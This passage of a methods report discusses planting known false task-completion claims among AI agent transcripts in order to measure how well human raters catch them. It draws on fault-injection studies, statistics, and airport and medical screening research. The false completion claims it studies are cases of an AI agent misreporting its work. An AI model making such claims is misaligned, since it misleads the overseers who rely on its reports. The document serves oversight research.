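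Individual mutants are much weaker substitutes. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* found that only about 10% of 32,002 mutants were strongly linked to any of 144 real faults. Existing mutation tools can also fail to reproduce faults in newer kinds of software. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that they could reproduce only 20% of the faults in collections from deep-learning programs, or 43% after excluding two collections that the tools could hardly handle.

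A score on artificial items may rank raters sensibly but leave whole kinds of failure untested. One remedy is to copy real failures. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that creates faults from the text of real bug reports. Its faults behaved more like the reported bugs than ordinary mutants did, although many still bore little resemblance to them. The equivalent for edited transcripts is to reproduce an error that a live agent made instead of deleting a random step.

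All of this evidence concerns automated tests, which run the program. A rater instead reads a transcript and may easily overlook a change that breaks dozens of tests.

### Recent comparisons of artificial and natural errors

Newer studies use language models as reviewers, which is closer to rating transcripts. For 42 designs, Mahmud's benchmark matches the same correct version with both a mutant and a real bug, which a model made while trying to write working code. The 12 reviewing models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a mutant stands out because it changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that its author wrote to look right. The same may be true of transcripts, because an agent that has gone wrong writes its later messages to fit its mistake, whereas an edit can leave a visible inconsistency at one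 point.

Mahmud's result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that artificial bugs were harder than natural ones, because the two studies got both kinds of bug in different ways. OpenAI's contractors tried to make their bugs subtle, and its natural bugs were ones that a person had already noticed. In Mahmud's study, a program made the mutants mechanically, and a simulator had found most of the natural bugs. We therefore can't infer much about a fault's difficulty from its being artificial unless we also know who or what made it and how the natural faults were found.

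An item can also be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent in some runs to insert a bug. In others they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the runs in which existing tests failed. The deliberate bugs clustered in a few types, such as data that two parts of a program share by mistake, which the instructions had suggested. The accidental bugs were spread across types much as human programmers' bugs are.

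The accidental bugs were unusually large, though, involving changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 2.6 for bugs taken from human programmers' edits. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of the accidental bugs, 55% of the deliberate ones and 64% of the human ones. The deliberate bugs were harder than the accidental ones for GPT-4o, so the order of difficulty depended on the model. Accidental bugs are also hard to produce on demand. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) rates bugs from feature work as highly realistic but notes that many attempts yield no usable bug.

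Putting more errors into one transcript would probably make it easier to rate correctly, because a rater needs to find only one serious error to reject a completion claim. Adding errors can make a repair task harder, because the agent has to repair the damage. When Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) added bugs to machine-learning programs in *BuggyMLE*, the best model's success rate at repair fell from 95% with one bug to 9% with about 50.

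Evidence from agent transcripts shows that the wrong test items can change which reviewer looks better. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared methods for finding the step at which a run first went wrong. One method, a simple classifier, saw only the words of a single step at a time, so it could not check that step against the rest of the run. The other, GPT-4.1, saw every step up to that point. The test contained 108 errors that researchers had injected and 55 that agents had made on their own.

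| Errors in the test | Share found by the one-step classifier | Share found by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected by researchers | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Made by agents on their own | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

A test with only injected errors would have ranked the classifier first, although it did far worse on natural ones. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the test was injected and most failures in agent tasks were natural. In agent tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Similarly, a human rater who relies on odd wording could outscore a careful colleague on injected failures but miss most of the real ones.

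### What failed runs look like now

Real failed runs are long. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed web-search runs by eight models. The average run had 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and three-quarters of the text came from tools. In ordinary English, 65,000 tokens is roughly 50,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read.

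*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, averaging 156 steps. It lists earlier collections of natural failures that average 22 to 52 steps. A large collection of runs with injected errors averages 7.5. The collections count steps differently, but an organiser who planted runs of seven or eight steps among much longer live ones would be testing raters on a much easier reading task.

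The error often comes long before the report. In half of the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error, and in 28% of the runs, more than 100 did. In one travel-planning run, the agent recorded a nightly room price as the price for two nights. It later corrected a different mistake in the budget but kept the wrong lodging total. The pattern differs in other tasks, so no single position is realistic for every queue. In the search runs, 46% of critical errors fell in the final third, while *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that errors in another collection of natural failures tend to come early.

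Most errors also give no immediate warning. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six models on desktop tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. Errors of perception accounted for 36% of the failures, errors about when to stop for 24%, bad planning for 21%, and slips such as clicking the wrong button for 19%. The first three kinds triggered no error message and typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. Planted items built around visible error messages would therefore overrepresent the failures that are easiest to see.

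The choice of agent model affects all of these properties. In the search runs, the average number of tool calls ranged from 7 for one model to 66 for another. Pooling failures from several models also gives the weakest models too much weight, because they fail most often. Of the 619 desktop failures, 27 came from GPT 5.5, 166 came from OpenCUA-72B, and 78% came from the three weakest models together. An organiser with a strong live agent who planted failures from this pool would mostly be planting mistakes made by weaker models.

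Zhang and colleagues had computer science students look for the step that caused each failure. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50%. In 38% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. An organiser should therefore not require raters to name one particular step. These figures don't predict how often raters will catch a planted failure, because the students knew that the run had failed, which a rater does not, but they had to find where the trouble began, while a rater can reject a false claim on any sound evidence.

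Research collections also leave out some of the failures that are hardest or easiest to diagnose. Liang and colleagues kept only runs in which annotators could identify the error from the transcript. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes dropping runs that failed only because a search tool kept timing out, since the cause was obvious. The published figures can help check whether planted items are plausible, but they cannot replace a sample from the organiser's own queue.

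### Matching planted items to live failures

No published study has tested a full matching procedure for human raters of agents. The following one is an inference from the evidence above.

1. **Sample live failures without relying on the raters.** Experts examine a random sample of completion claims, including ones that raters approved. Where false claims are rare, each batch will yield only a few, so the organiser should add to the sample month by month and use state checks wherever live tasks have them.

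2. **Record the five properties of each failure.** To measure difficulty, the organiser gives the transcript to several experienced raters who do not know the verdict and will not meet the item later, and counts how many reject the claim for a sound reason. The same people should try the planted items, so that the two sets of figures are comparable.

3. **Compare live and planted failures in broad groups.** If 5 of 20 live failures are of one kind, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, so fine matching would be false precision. Two or three groups each for kind and length are enough at first. For the position of the error, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* offers a simple method: its researchers divided runs into thirds and sampled injected failures according to the third in which the error fell.

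4. **Fill each group at random.** Recent failures by the agents now in the queue come first. Edited runs can fill the groups that remain short, preferably by copying errors seen in live work. The organiser should discard an item if its verdict is doubtful or its evidence is missing, but not because too many or too few people caught it.

5. **Weight the scores by the live mix.** Some mismatch will remain, and the organiser can correct for it with the weighted sum described earlier. Reporting the hit rate for each group as well will show whether raters are missing one kind of failure entirely.

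6. **Renew the items when the agents change.** A new model makes different mistakes, and it may complete the tasks that used to trip its predecessor. Sonwane and colleagues warn that their own method will lose its value if models stop introducing bugs by accident, and Wu and colleagues observe that hand-built tests for AI models can become too easy within months. The arrival of a new agent should therefore prompt a fresh sample of live failures.

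When new items replace old ones, each rater should see some of both for a while. Suppose the hit rate was 80% on the old items and is 65% on the new ones. If raters still catch 80% of old items they have not seen before, the new items are harder. If their hit rate on old items has also fallen to 65%, the raters are probably checking less carefully.

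## What does a rater's score on planted items show, and how many items does it take?

If a rater rejects 16 of 20 planted false claims, the organiser can conclude that the rater catches about 80% of the false claims in live work only if three assumptions hold. Even then, 20 items give only a rough estimate.

The planted false claims have to be about as hard to catch as the live ones. Raters must not recognise them as planted, because a rater who does can reject the claim without checking it. Raters also have to work equally hard on planted and live items, and their effort can differ even if they never recognise a planted item. For example, if the organiser plants transcripts only during a rater's first week, the rater may check everything that week and skim afterwards, in which case the score will be too high for the later work.

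Crime laboratories test their analysts with samples whose answers the organisers know, and these tests provide some evidence that people try harder when they know they are being tested. Analysts usually know when they are taking such a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories received both announced tests and disguised samples that looked like routine casework. Analysts made more errors on the disguised samples, both false positives and false negatives. Extra effort may not be the whole explanation, because *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) notes that announced tests are often too easy.

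Radiologists show a similar difference. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in an announced session, they missed 12%. Cancer was present in about 1% of scans in the clinic and half of those in the session. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference in misses mainly to this difference in prevalence, and doubt that motivation explains it. Whatever the cause, the announced session would have greatly overstated how well the radiologists detected cancer in the clinic.

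### How precise a hit rate is

If a rater catches a fraction *h* of *n* planted false claims, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*). A range extending that far on either side of the score will contain the rater's true hit rate about 95 times in 100. The table gives the margin for a score of 80% and shows the effect of requiring a score of at least 75%.

| Planted false claims | Margin around 80% | Chance that a rater who truly catches 80% fails | Chance that a rater who truly catches 60% passes |
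|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 20% | 13% |
| 50 | ±11 points | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 9% | 0.1% |

If 50 raters each truly catch 80% of the planted false claims, a 20-item test would still fail about ten of them by chance. Comparing two raters takes even more items. If one scores 80% and the other 65% on 20 items each, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is 27 points. With 100 items each, it is 12 points, just small enough to tell the two raters apart.

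The simple formula is unreliable for small sets and extreme scores. It gives a rater who catches 20 out of 20 a margin of zero, although someone whose true catch rate is 83% would get a perfect score about once in 40 attempts. One remedy is to add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating. For a score of 16 out of 20, this changes the range from roughly 62% to 98% to roughly 58% to 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses adjustments of this kind.

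Adding items takes a lot of rating time. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 100 planted false claims take a rater 33 hours, and 100 control items take another 33.

### Why the hit rate needs controls beside it

Controls matter even if nobody rejects every claim, because a rater can raise the hit rate simply by rejecting more of them. For example, a rater who checks every transcript might catch 60% of the false claims and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. If the rater then gets impatient, rejects half of the transcripts unread and checks the rest as before, the hit rate rises to 80%, because every false claim in the unread half counts as caught. The false-alarm rate also rises, from 5% to about 53%, but without controls the organiser would see only what looks like a large improvement.

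Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure can make a rater who passes everything look better than a careful one. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) gives an example from a project that paid online workers to sort websites for advertisers. If 85% of the sites suit a general audience and 15% are pornographic, a worker who marks every site as suitable is wrong 15% of the time, while a conscientious worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time. The same would happen in a planted set made up mostly of controls.

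Professionals differ a great deal in how readily they suspect a problem. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied 74 airport screeners who judged X-ray images of checked luggage. The system planted images of whole bags, half with a bomb and half without, so the harmless ones served as controls. False-alarm rates varied substantially among screeners, and Hofer and Schwaninger conclude that the hit rate alone is a doubtful measure of a screener's ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones.

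The false-alarm rate also has a margin of error, and the margin for the gap between the two rates combines the uncertainty in both. The rater who rejected 14 of 20 false claims and 3 of 20 controls has a gap of 55 percentage points, with a margin of about 25 points either way. This is enough to show that the rater is not approving or rejecting at random, but it shows little beyond that.

### Reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

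To rank raters, an organiser needs to know how much their true hit rates differ, as well as the margin of error on each rater's score. A margin of 8 points is small if true hit rates run from 30% to 95%, but too large for ranking if they all lie between 78% and 82%.

Reliability measures this. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between raters:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

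A reliability of 1 would mean that all the differences in scores are real, and 0 that they are all chance. To estimate it, researchers often split each person's items into two halves, calculate a score on each half, and see how closely the two scores correlate across people. The correlation understates the reliability of the full set, because each half contains only half the items. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If a test has reliability *r*₁ and someone makes it *k* times as long with similar items, its new reliability is:

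*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

If two halves of 50 items correlate at 0.54, for example, the full 100 items have a reliability of 0.70. By the same formula, raising reliability from *r*₁ to *r*₂ requires *k* times as many items, where *k* = *r*₂(1 − *r*₁) / (*r*₁(1 − *r*₂)). The following figures start from 100 items with a reliability of 0.70.

| Planted false claims per rater | Reliability |
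|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 171 | 0.80 |
| 386 | 0.90 |

The starting point of 0.70 at 100 items comes from airports.

### What airport screeners' scores predict

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of scores on planted items. At the European airport studied, X-ray machines projected stored images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items into the scans of 2.9% of cabin bags. If the screener pressed the alarm button, the system recorded a hit and revealed that the item was a projection. The data cover 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners over four years.

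The researchers divided the data into half-years and, within each, paired each screener's consecutive images. They randomly assigned one image from each pair to each of two sets, then correlated the hit rates on the two sets across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times for each number of images, from 5 to 50 per set. The results closely followed the Spearman-Brown formula. The formula could have fit poorly, because it assumes that all the items measure one stable ability, while the projected images varied greatly in difficulty and each appeared at a random place in a different bag.

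Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The researchers' summary figure of about 100 images applies to the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%. Across all eight half-years, the average was 125 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

The requirement grew because scores crowded together near the top. Chance errors became smaller over the four years, but real differences between screeners shrank faster. Screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the stored images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. If an organiser of transcript ratings replaced the easiest planted items in this way, they would have to weight the scores by difficulty to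 estimate the hit rate on live transcripts.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues used 1,184 of these tests, on 468 screeners, to see whether scores on projected images predicted who would find the real items. (The description of the sample gives 1,194 tests and 474 screeners.) After controlling for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine, they found that the odds of finding the real item were about 46% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on projected images. Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests on average. For a screener with that chance of success, a hit rate one standard deviation higher on projected images corresponds to a chance of about 85%.

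This is good evidence that planted items can distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but the hit rate may not carry over unchanged. Screeners caught more of the projected items than of the real ones, and Buser and colleagues warn against reading a score of 90% as a 90% chance of finding a real threat. The prediction also used an average of 1,072 images per screener, far more than 100, including some from the six months after the covert test. The hit rates may partly reflect how readily screeners reject any bag. False-alarm rates would help check this, but the system did not record usable ones because screeners often rejected ordinary bags for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

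An earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger found weaker results for cabin baggage. They correlated each screener's hit rate on even-numbered days with the same screener's hit rate on odd-numbered days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, it was 0.70 with one month and 0.94 with sixteen. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that cabin scores could differ little because nearly everyone caught the images, and that placing threats randomly in passengers' bags added chance variation in difficulty. In checked luggage, the images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in a given bag. Correcting for the halved data raises the seven-month cabin correlation only to about 0.50, so splitting the data does not explain the difference.

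Evidence that scores on planted images predict covert-test results was also mixed before the 2025 study. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (2018), Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe mainly wanted to validate a short tablet-based test for American airport officers. According to Buser and colleagues, they also compared scores on planted images with covert-test results, and found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

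A weak correlation is weaker evidence against the projected-image scores than it looks if each officer faced only a few covert tests. If one covert test is about as informative as one projected image, then by the Spearman-Brown formula a score from three covert tests would have a reliability of about 0.07. Even if both kinds of test measured exactly the same skill, that score would correlate at only about 0.2 with a score from 100 projected images. Validating planted transcripts against a handful of expert audits per rater will have the same problem.

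### How far the figure of 100 items carries over

Applying the airport figure to transcript raters is an inference, and the figure could be too high or too low for them. The number of items needed depends mainly on how much raters' true hit rates vary. The figures below show how many items are needed for a reliability of 0.7 at different levels of variation, assuming an average hit rate of 80% and a random selection of items for each rater.

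| Standard deviation of raters' true hit rates | False claims per rater for a reliability of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 150 |
| 10 points | about 35 |
| 15 points | about 15 |

A reliability of 0.7 at 100 images implies that the airport screeners' true hit rates had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 percentage points. Those screeners had all passed selection, training and certification. Newly hired transcript raters probably vary more, because some check everything and others check nothing, so fewer items might be enough to rank them. After the organiser dismisses or retrains the people who never check, the raters will be more alike, and ranking them will take more items.

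Planted items can also accumulate much faster at the airport than in transcript rating. A screener there saw an average of 345 projected images every six months. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags, so each screener checked about 12,000 bags in that time. A rater who spends 20 minutes on each transcript would need 4,000 hours to rate 12,000 transcripts.

### From a score to the live queue

An organiser usually cares more about what a score implies for live work than about the score itself. Three short calculations are enough to answer most questions about this.

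Raters' hit rate on planted items can be used to estimate how many false claims they approve in live work. If 2% of completion claims are false, 1,000 live claims contain 20 false ones, and raters with a hit rate of 80% catch 16 and approve 4. If that hit rate was measured on 100 planted items, its margin of error is 8 percentage points, so the number approved could be between about 2 and 6.

The share of completion claims that are false matters at least as much as the hit rate. By a rough estimate from Advani's counts of customer-service runs, about 7% of completion claims were false, assuming that every successful run ended with such a claim. The share differed greatly between domains.

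| Domain | Share of completion claims that are false | False claims approved per 1,000, at a hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 11% | 22 |
| Retail | 12% | 24 |
| Telecom | 0.4% | 1 |

The same raters would therefore let through more than 20 times as many false claims in the airline and retail queues as in the telecom queue.

**What if raters recognise some planted items?** Raters sometimes do spot them. Analysts at the Houston laboratory that Hundl and colleagues describe identified 51 of more than 900 disguised test cases. Suppose raters recognise a fraction *c* of the planted false claims and reject those without checking. The observed hit rate is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*h*, where *h* is the hit rate on items they have to check. Rearranging gives:

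true hit rate = (observed hit rate − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If a rater rejects 80 of 100 planted false claims, including 30 they recognised as planted, they caught 50 of the other 70, so their true hit rate is 71%. In the queue with 2% false claims, they would approve about 6 false claims per 1,000 live claims, instead of the 4 implied by an 80% hit rate. If they had recognised half of the planted items, the true rate would be 60%. Excluding recognised items also widens the margin of error, from 8 points to about 11 when 30% are recognised.

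The organiser rarely knows *c*, so it helps to calculate the result for several plausible values. The formula also assumes that a rater who recognises a planted item knows the verdict. If false claims and controls look equally planted, the rater still has to check a recognised item, but may check it more carefully than usual. If such a rater catches 95% of the recognised false claims, an observed rate of 80% with *c* at 30% would mean a hit rate of about 74% on the rest.

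**How many live claims are false?** The share of live claims that raters reject is a mixture of real catches and false alarms. If *q* is the share of claims that are false, raters reject a share *r* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose raters with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reject 65 of 1,000 live claims, or 6.5%. The formula estimates that (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, of the claims are false.

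When false claims are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It is 2% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but rises to 3.3% if the true rate is 4% and falls to 0.7% if it is 6%. With 100 planted false claims and 100 controls, the full margin of error on the 2% estimate is about 6 points, which makes it nearly useless. Even with 1,000 controls, the margin is almost 3 points.

Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of test items between planted false claims and controls to minimise the margin. In this example, their approach calls for about 27 controls for every planted false claim, because nearly all live claims are true and errors on true claims therefore affect the margin most. Measuring each rater's hit rate requires a very different mix.

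Having an expert re-examine the 65 rejected claims would take less work. If the expert confirms that 16 are false, and raters catch 80% of false claims, the total is about 16 / 0.80, or 20. This calculation doesn't need the false-alarm rate, and the margin shrinks to about 1 point. It still needs a trustworthy hit rate, which can come only from the planted items.

All three calculations fail if the rates measured on planted items do not apply to the live ones. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for different models. For one automated judge, the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate was about 38 points on biology answers from one model, but only 9 points on answers from another. Applying the same correction to both models can then reverse their order. Fiedler found a comparison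 in which the corrected figures favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

The correction formula divides by the gap, so a smaller gap magnifies any mismatch more. Fiedler's judges were language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Raters may catch one agent's false claims much more easily than another's, for instance because the first agent's reports are shorter. An organiser who uses ratings to compare two agents should therefore plant items from both and calculate a separate rate for each.

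### Judging one rater or the whole pool

Buser and colleagues cite the usual standards from psychological testing. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. If transcript raters differ as little as the airport screeners did, meeting this higher standard would take somewhere between 170 and 390 planted false claims per rater, plus controls, which few projects could provide.

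Gross failures take far fewer items to detect. A rater who catches 80% of false claims would miss five in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. Five straight misses with no rejected controls are therefore strong evidence that someone is approving claims without checking. Before acting, the organiser should check how other raters did on the same five items, in case the items are at fault. In a large project, a few careful raters will also eventually have such a streak by chance.

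A fixed pass mark is hard to justify for raters in the middle of the range. If the requirement is 75%, a rater who scores 14 out of 20 fails, but their true hit rate could be well above 75%. The organiser can instead use such a score to decide whose live work to audit next, which does little harm if the score was bad luck.

Scoring a whole pool of raters takes far fewer items per person than scoring each rater individually. If 50 raters each see four planted false claims, a pooled hit rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, based on 200 judgments. That is precise enough to estimate how many false claims raters miss, or to notice that new instructions have raised the hit rate from 70% to 80% between two such rounds. Evans and colleagues pooled the scores of their 14 radiologists in this way. Each saw only about eight test scans, roughly half of them with cancer, which was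 too few to judge anyone individually. Together they missed 30% of the 50 cancers, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

The 200 judgments should cover many different transcripts. If all 50 raters see the same four, the organiser learns mostly about those four failures rather than failures in general. Raters should also get planted items in proportion to the live work they do. Otherwise, people who rate only occasionally count too heavily in the pooled score.

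A small number of items can also help when several people rate each transcript and the organiser uses the scores only to combine their answers. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) calculated how many questions with known answers make the combined result most accurate when each worker has a fixed workload. In their simplest model, the best number is roughly the square root of the workload, or about 20 for someone who answers 400 questions. It rises to just over 30 if workers also differ in how consistent they are. A method that also compares workers' answers to the other questions needs fewer still. They studied numerical estimates, such as prices and the margins of football games, so the rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts on transcripts.

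## What share of the rating queue should be planted?

Crowdsourcing companies and airports have planted items with known answers for years, but in very different proportions. On Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform formerly called CrowdFlower and now part of Appen, workers first took an entry quiz made up entirely of test questions, then saw one test question on each page of work. The quiz was as long as a page, according to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. Appen's *Quality Management* gives the usual page length as five to ten items, so test questions typically made up 10% to 20% of the work after the quiz. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which used paid crowd workers to judge logical statements, cites the same range as good practice.

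Airports plant much less, projecting false threats onto 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser and colleagues. By contrast, one image in three had a known answer in an experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which is the closest published test of how the mix of planted items affects live work.

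These shares reflect different aims. A crowdsourcing platform has to decide quickly whether to keep a worker who may leave within the hour, and it also uses test questions to teach the rules of the job. An airport employs the same screeners for years and wants to measure their performance, make threats less rare and keep screeners motivated through feedback. Even a 2.9% share gives each screener hundreds of projected images every half-year, and each detected image takes extra time because the screener has to inspect the bag again without it. DiagnosUs ranks contestants by their answers to the known images, so a contest of a few hundred images needs many known ones.

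The percentages also measure different things. All the images projected into cabin bags show threats, whereas test questions on a crowdsourcing platform include some with "yes" as the right answer and some with "no". Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends equal numbers of each. If an organiser of transcript ratings follows that advice and plants 10% of the queue, 5% of the queue will be planted false claims and 5% will be controls.

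### How the share affects cost

Transcripts take much longer to check than bags or pictures. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each of 225 agent transcripts from industrial maintenance tasks, checking for invented facts, skipped steps and similar faults. The table assumes 10 minutes per transcript and shows how long one rater has to work to see 100 planted items.

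| Planted share | Transcripts rated | Hours of rating | Weeks at 30 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 56 |
| 3% | 3,333 | 556 | 19 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 333 | 11 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 167 | 6 |
| 20% | 500 | 83 | 3 |

The 100 planted items take about 17 hours to rate, whatever their share of the queue. A higher share gives the organiser a score sooner, but more of the wage bill goes to transcripts whose verdicts the organiser already knows. For a fixed number of live transcripts, a 5% share adds about 5% to the rating time, a 10% share adds 11%, and a share of one third adds 50%.

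All the hours in the table double if each transcript takes 20 minutes to rate, or if the organiser plants 100 false claims and a control for each. With either change, a rater with a 5% planted share needs 667 hours, or about five months, and the developer may have replaced the agent by then.

Scoring the whole pool of raters is much faster. If 50 raters each work 30 hours a week at 10 minutes per transcript, a 5% share gives each rater nine planted items a week. If half of those contain false claims, the organiser collects about 225 judgments of them every week, enough to estimate the pool's hit rate fairly precisely.

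### People miss more when targets are rare

Planting a small share of items takes up little of the raters' time, but it leaves false claims rare in the queue, and people tend to miss rare targets. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

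People probably miss rare targets both because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching for rare targets had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, answered "absent" faster and looked at fewer objects.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with their performance when 40% to 60% did. The analysis separated two quantities:

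- Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else.
- The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target.

On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, while sensitivity hardly changed. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction was very consistent.

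Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. This makes sense if people learn from feedback how rare targets are, since they are mostly told that nothing was there. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested this with 803 DiagnosUs users who classified pictures of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. Each block had 80 pictures, 20% or 50% of them showing melanoma, and users learned the right answer either after every picture or never. With feedback, they missed more melanomas in the 20% blocks. Without it, the difference in their criterion was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction.

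People can also learn in other ways that targets are rare. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. The students knew what share of the images showed one, but got no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because most students were inclined to call cells non-cancerous. Having several people rate each transcript may therefore do little to correct a shared reluctance to reject claims.

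Nobody has measured the prevalence effect in people who rate agent transcripts. Rating a transcript differs from scanning an image, but the rater still has to decide when to stop looking and how much evidence justifies a rejection. If only 2% of completion claims are false, raters will probably stop too early and approve too readily.

### How planting changes the raters it measures

Planting false claims makes them more common in the queue, which may change how raters work. Epping and colleagues tested this kind of effect with 290 DiagnosUs users, who again looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images in the queue were known images, and users got feedback only on these. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the known images for some users and 50% for others, but always 20% of the live images.

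When 20% of both the known and the live images showed cancerous cells, users who gave yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the live cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the harmless ones. When 50% of the known images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer of the live ones but raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The live images had the same mix in both groups, so the difference came from the known images. It could have come from the feedback or from users seeing more cancerous cells, since the change raised their share of the whole queue from 20% to 30%.

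The effect carried over to AI models that the researchers trained on the users' combined answers. The models missed more cancerous cells when the labels came from users who had seen cancerous cells in 20% of the known images. This suggests that the choice of planted items could affect agents trained on ratings as well as the raters.

Planting can improve detection without raising false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. One block had 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T. Another had the same mix plus 50 planted trials, all with a T. Students found more of the Ts in ordinary trials when the block included planted ones, and false alarms stayed at about 1% or 2%. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the hit rate for the one planted more often rose from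 70.5% to 78.9%. The effect did not depend on feedback, although students who got feedback did better overall.

False alarms may have stayed low because a T is hard to mistake for an L once someone looks straight at it. It is harder to be sure whether a blood cell is cancerous or whether an agent's claim is true. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies in an earlier series of experiments. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and the bursts also raised false alarms.

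The standard signal detection model shows what this trade-off could mean for a rating queue. The figures below assume that raters' sensitivity stays the same while their criterion loosens as the planted share rises. They also assume that the evidence against a false claim is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations stronger than the evidence against a true one, and that 20 of 1,000 live claims are false.

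| Raters' criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False claims approved | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 2.4% | 6 | 24 |
| Middling | 80% | 4.9% | 4 | 48 |
| Loose | 90% | 11.2% | 2 | 109 |

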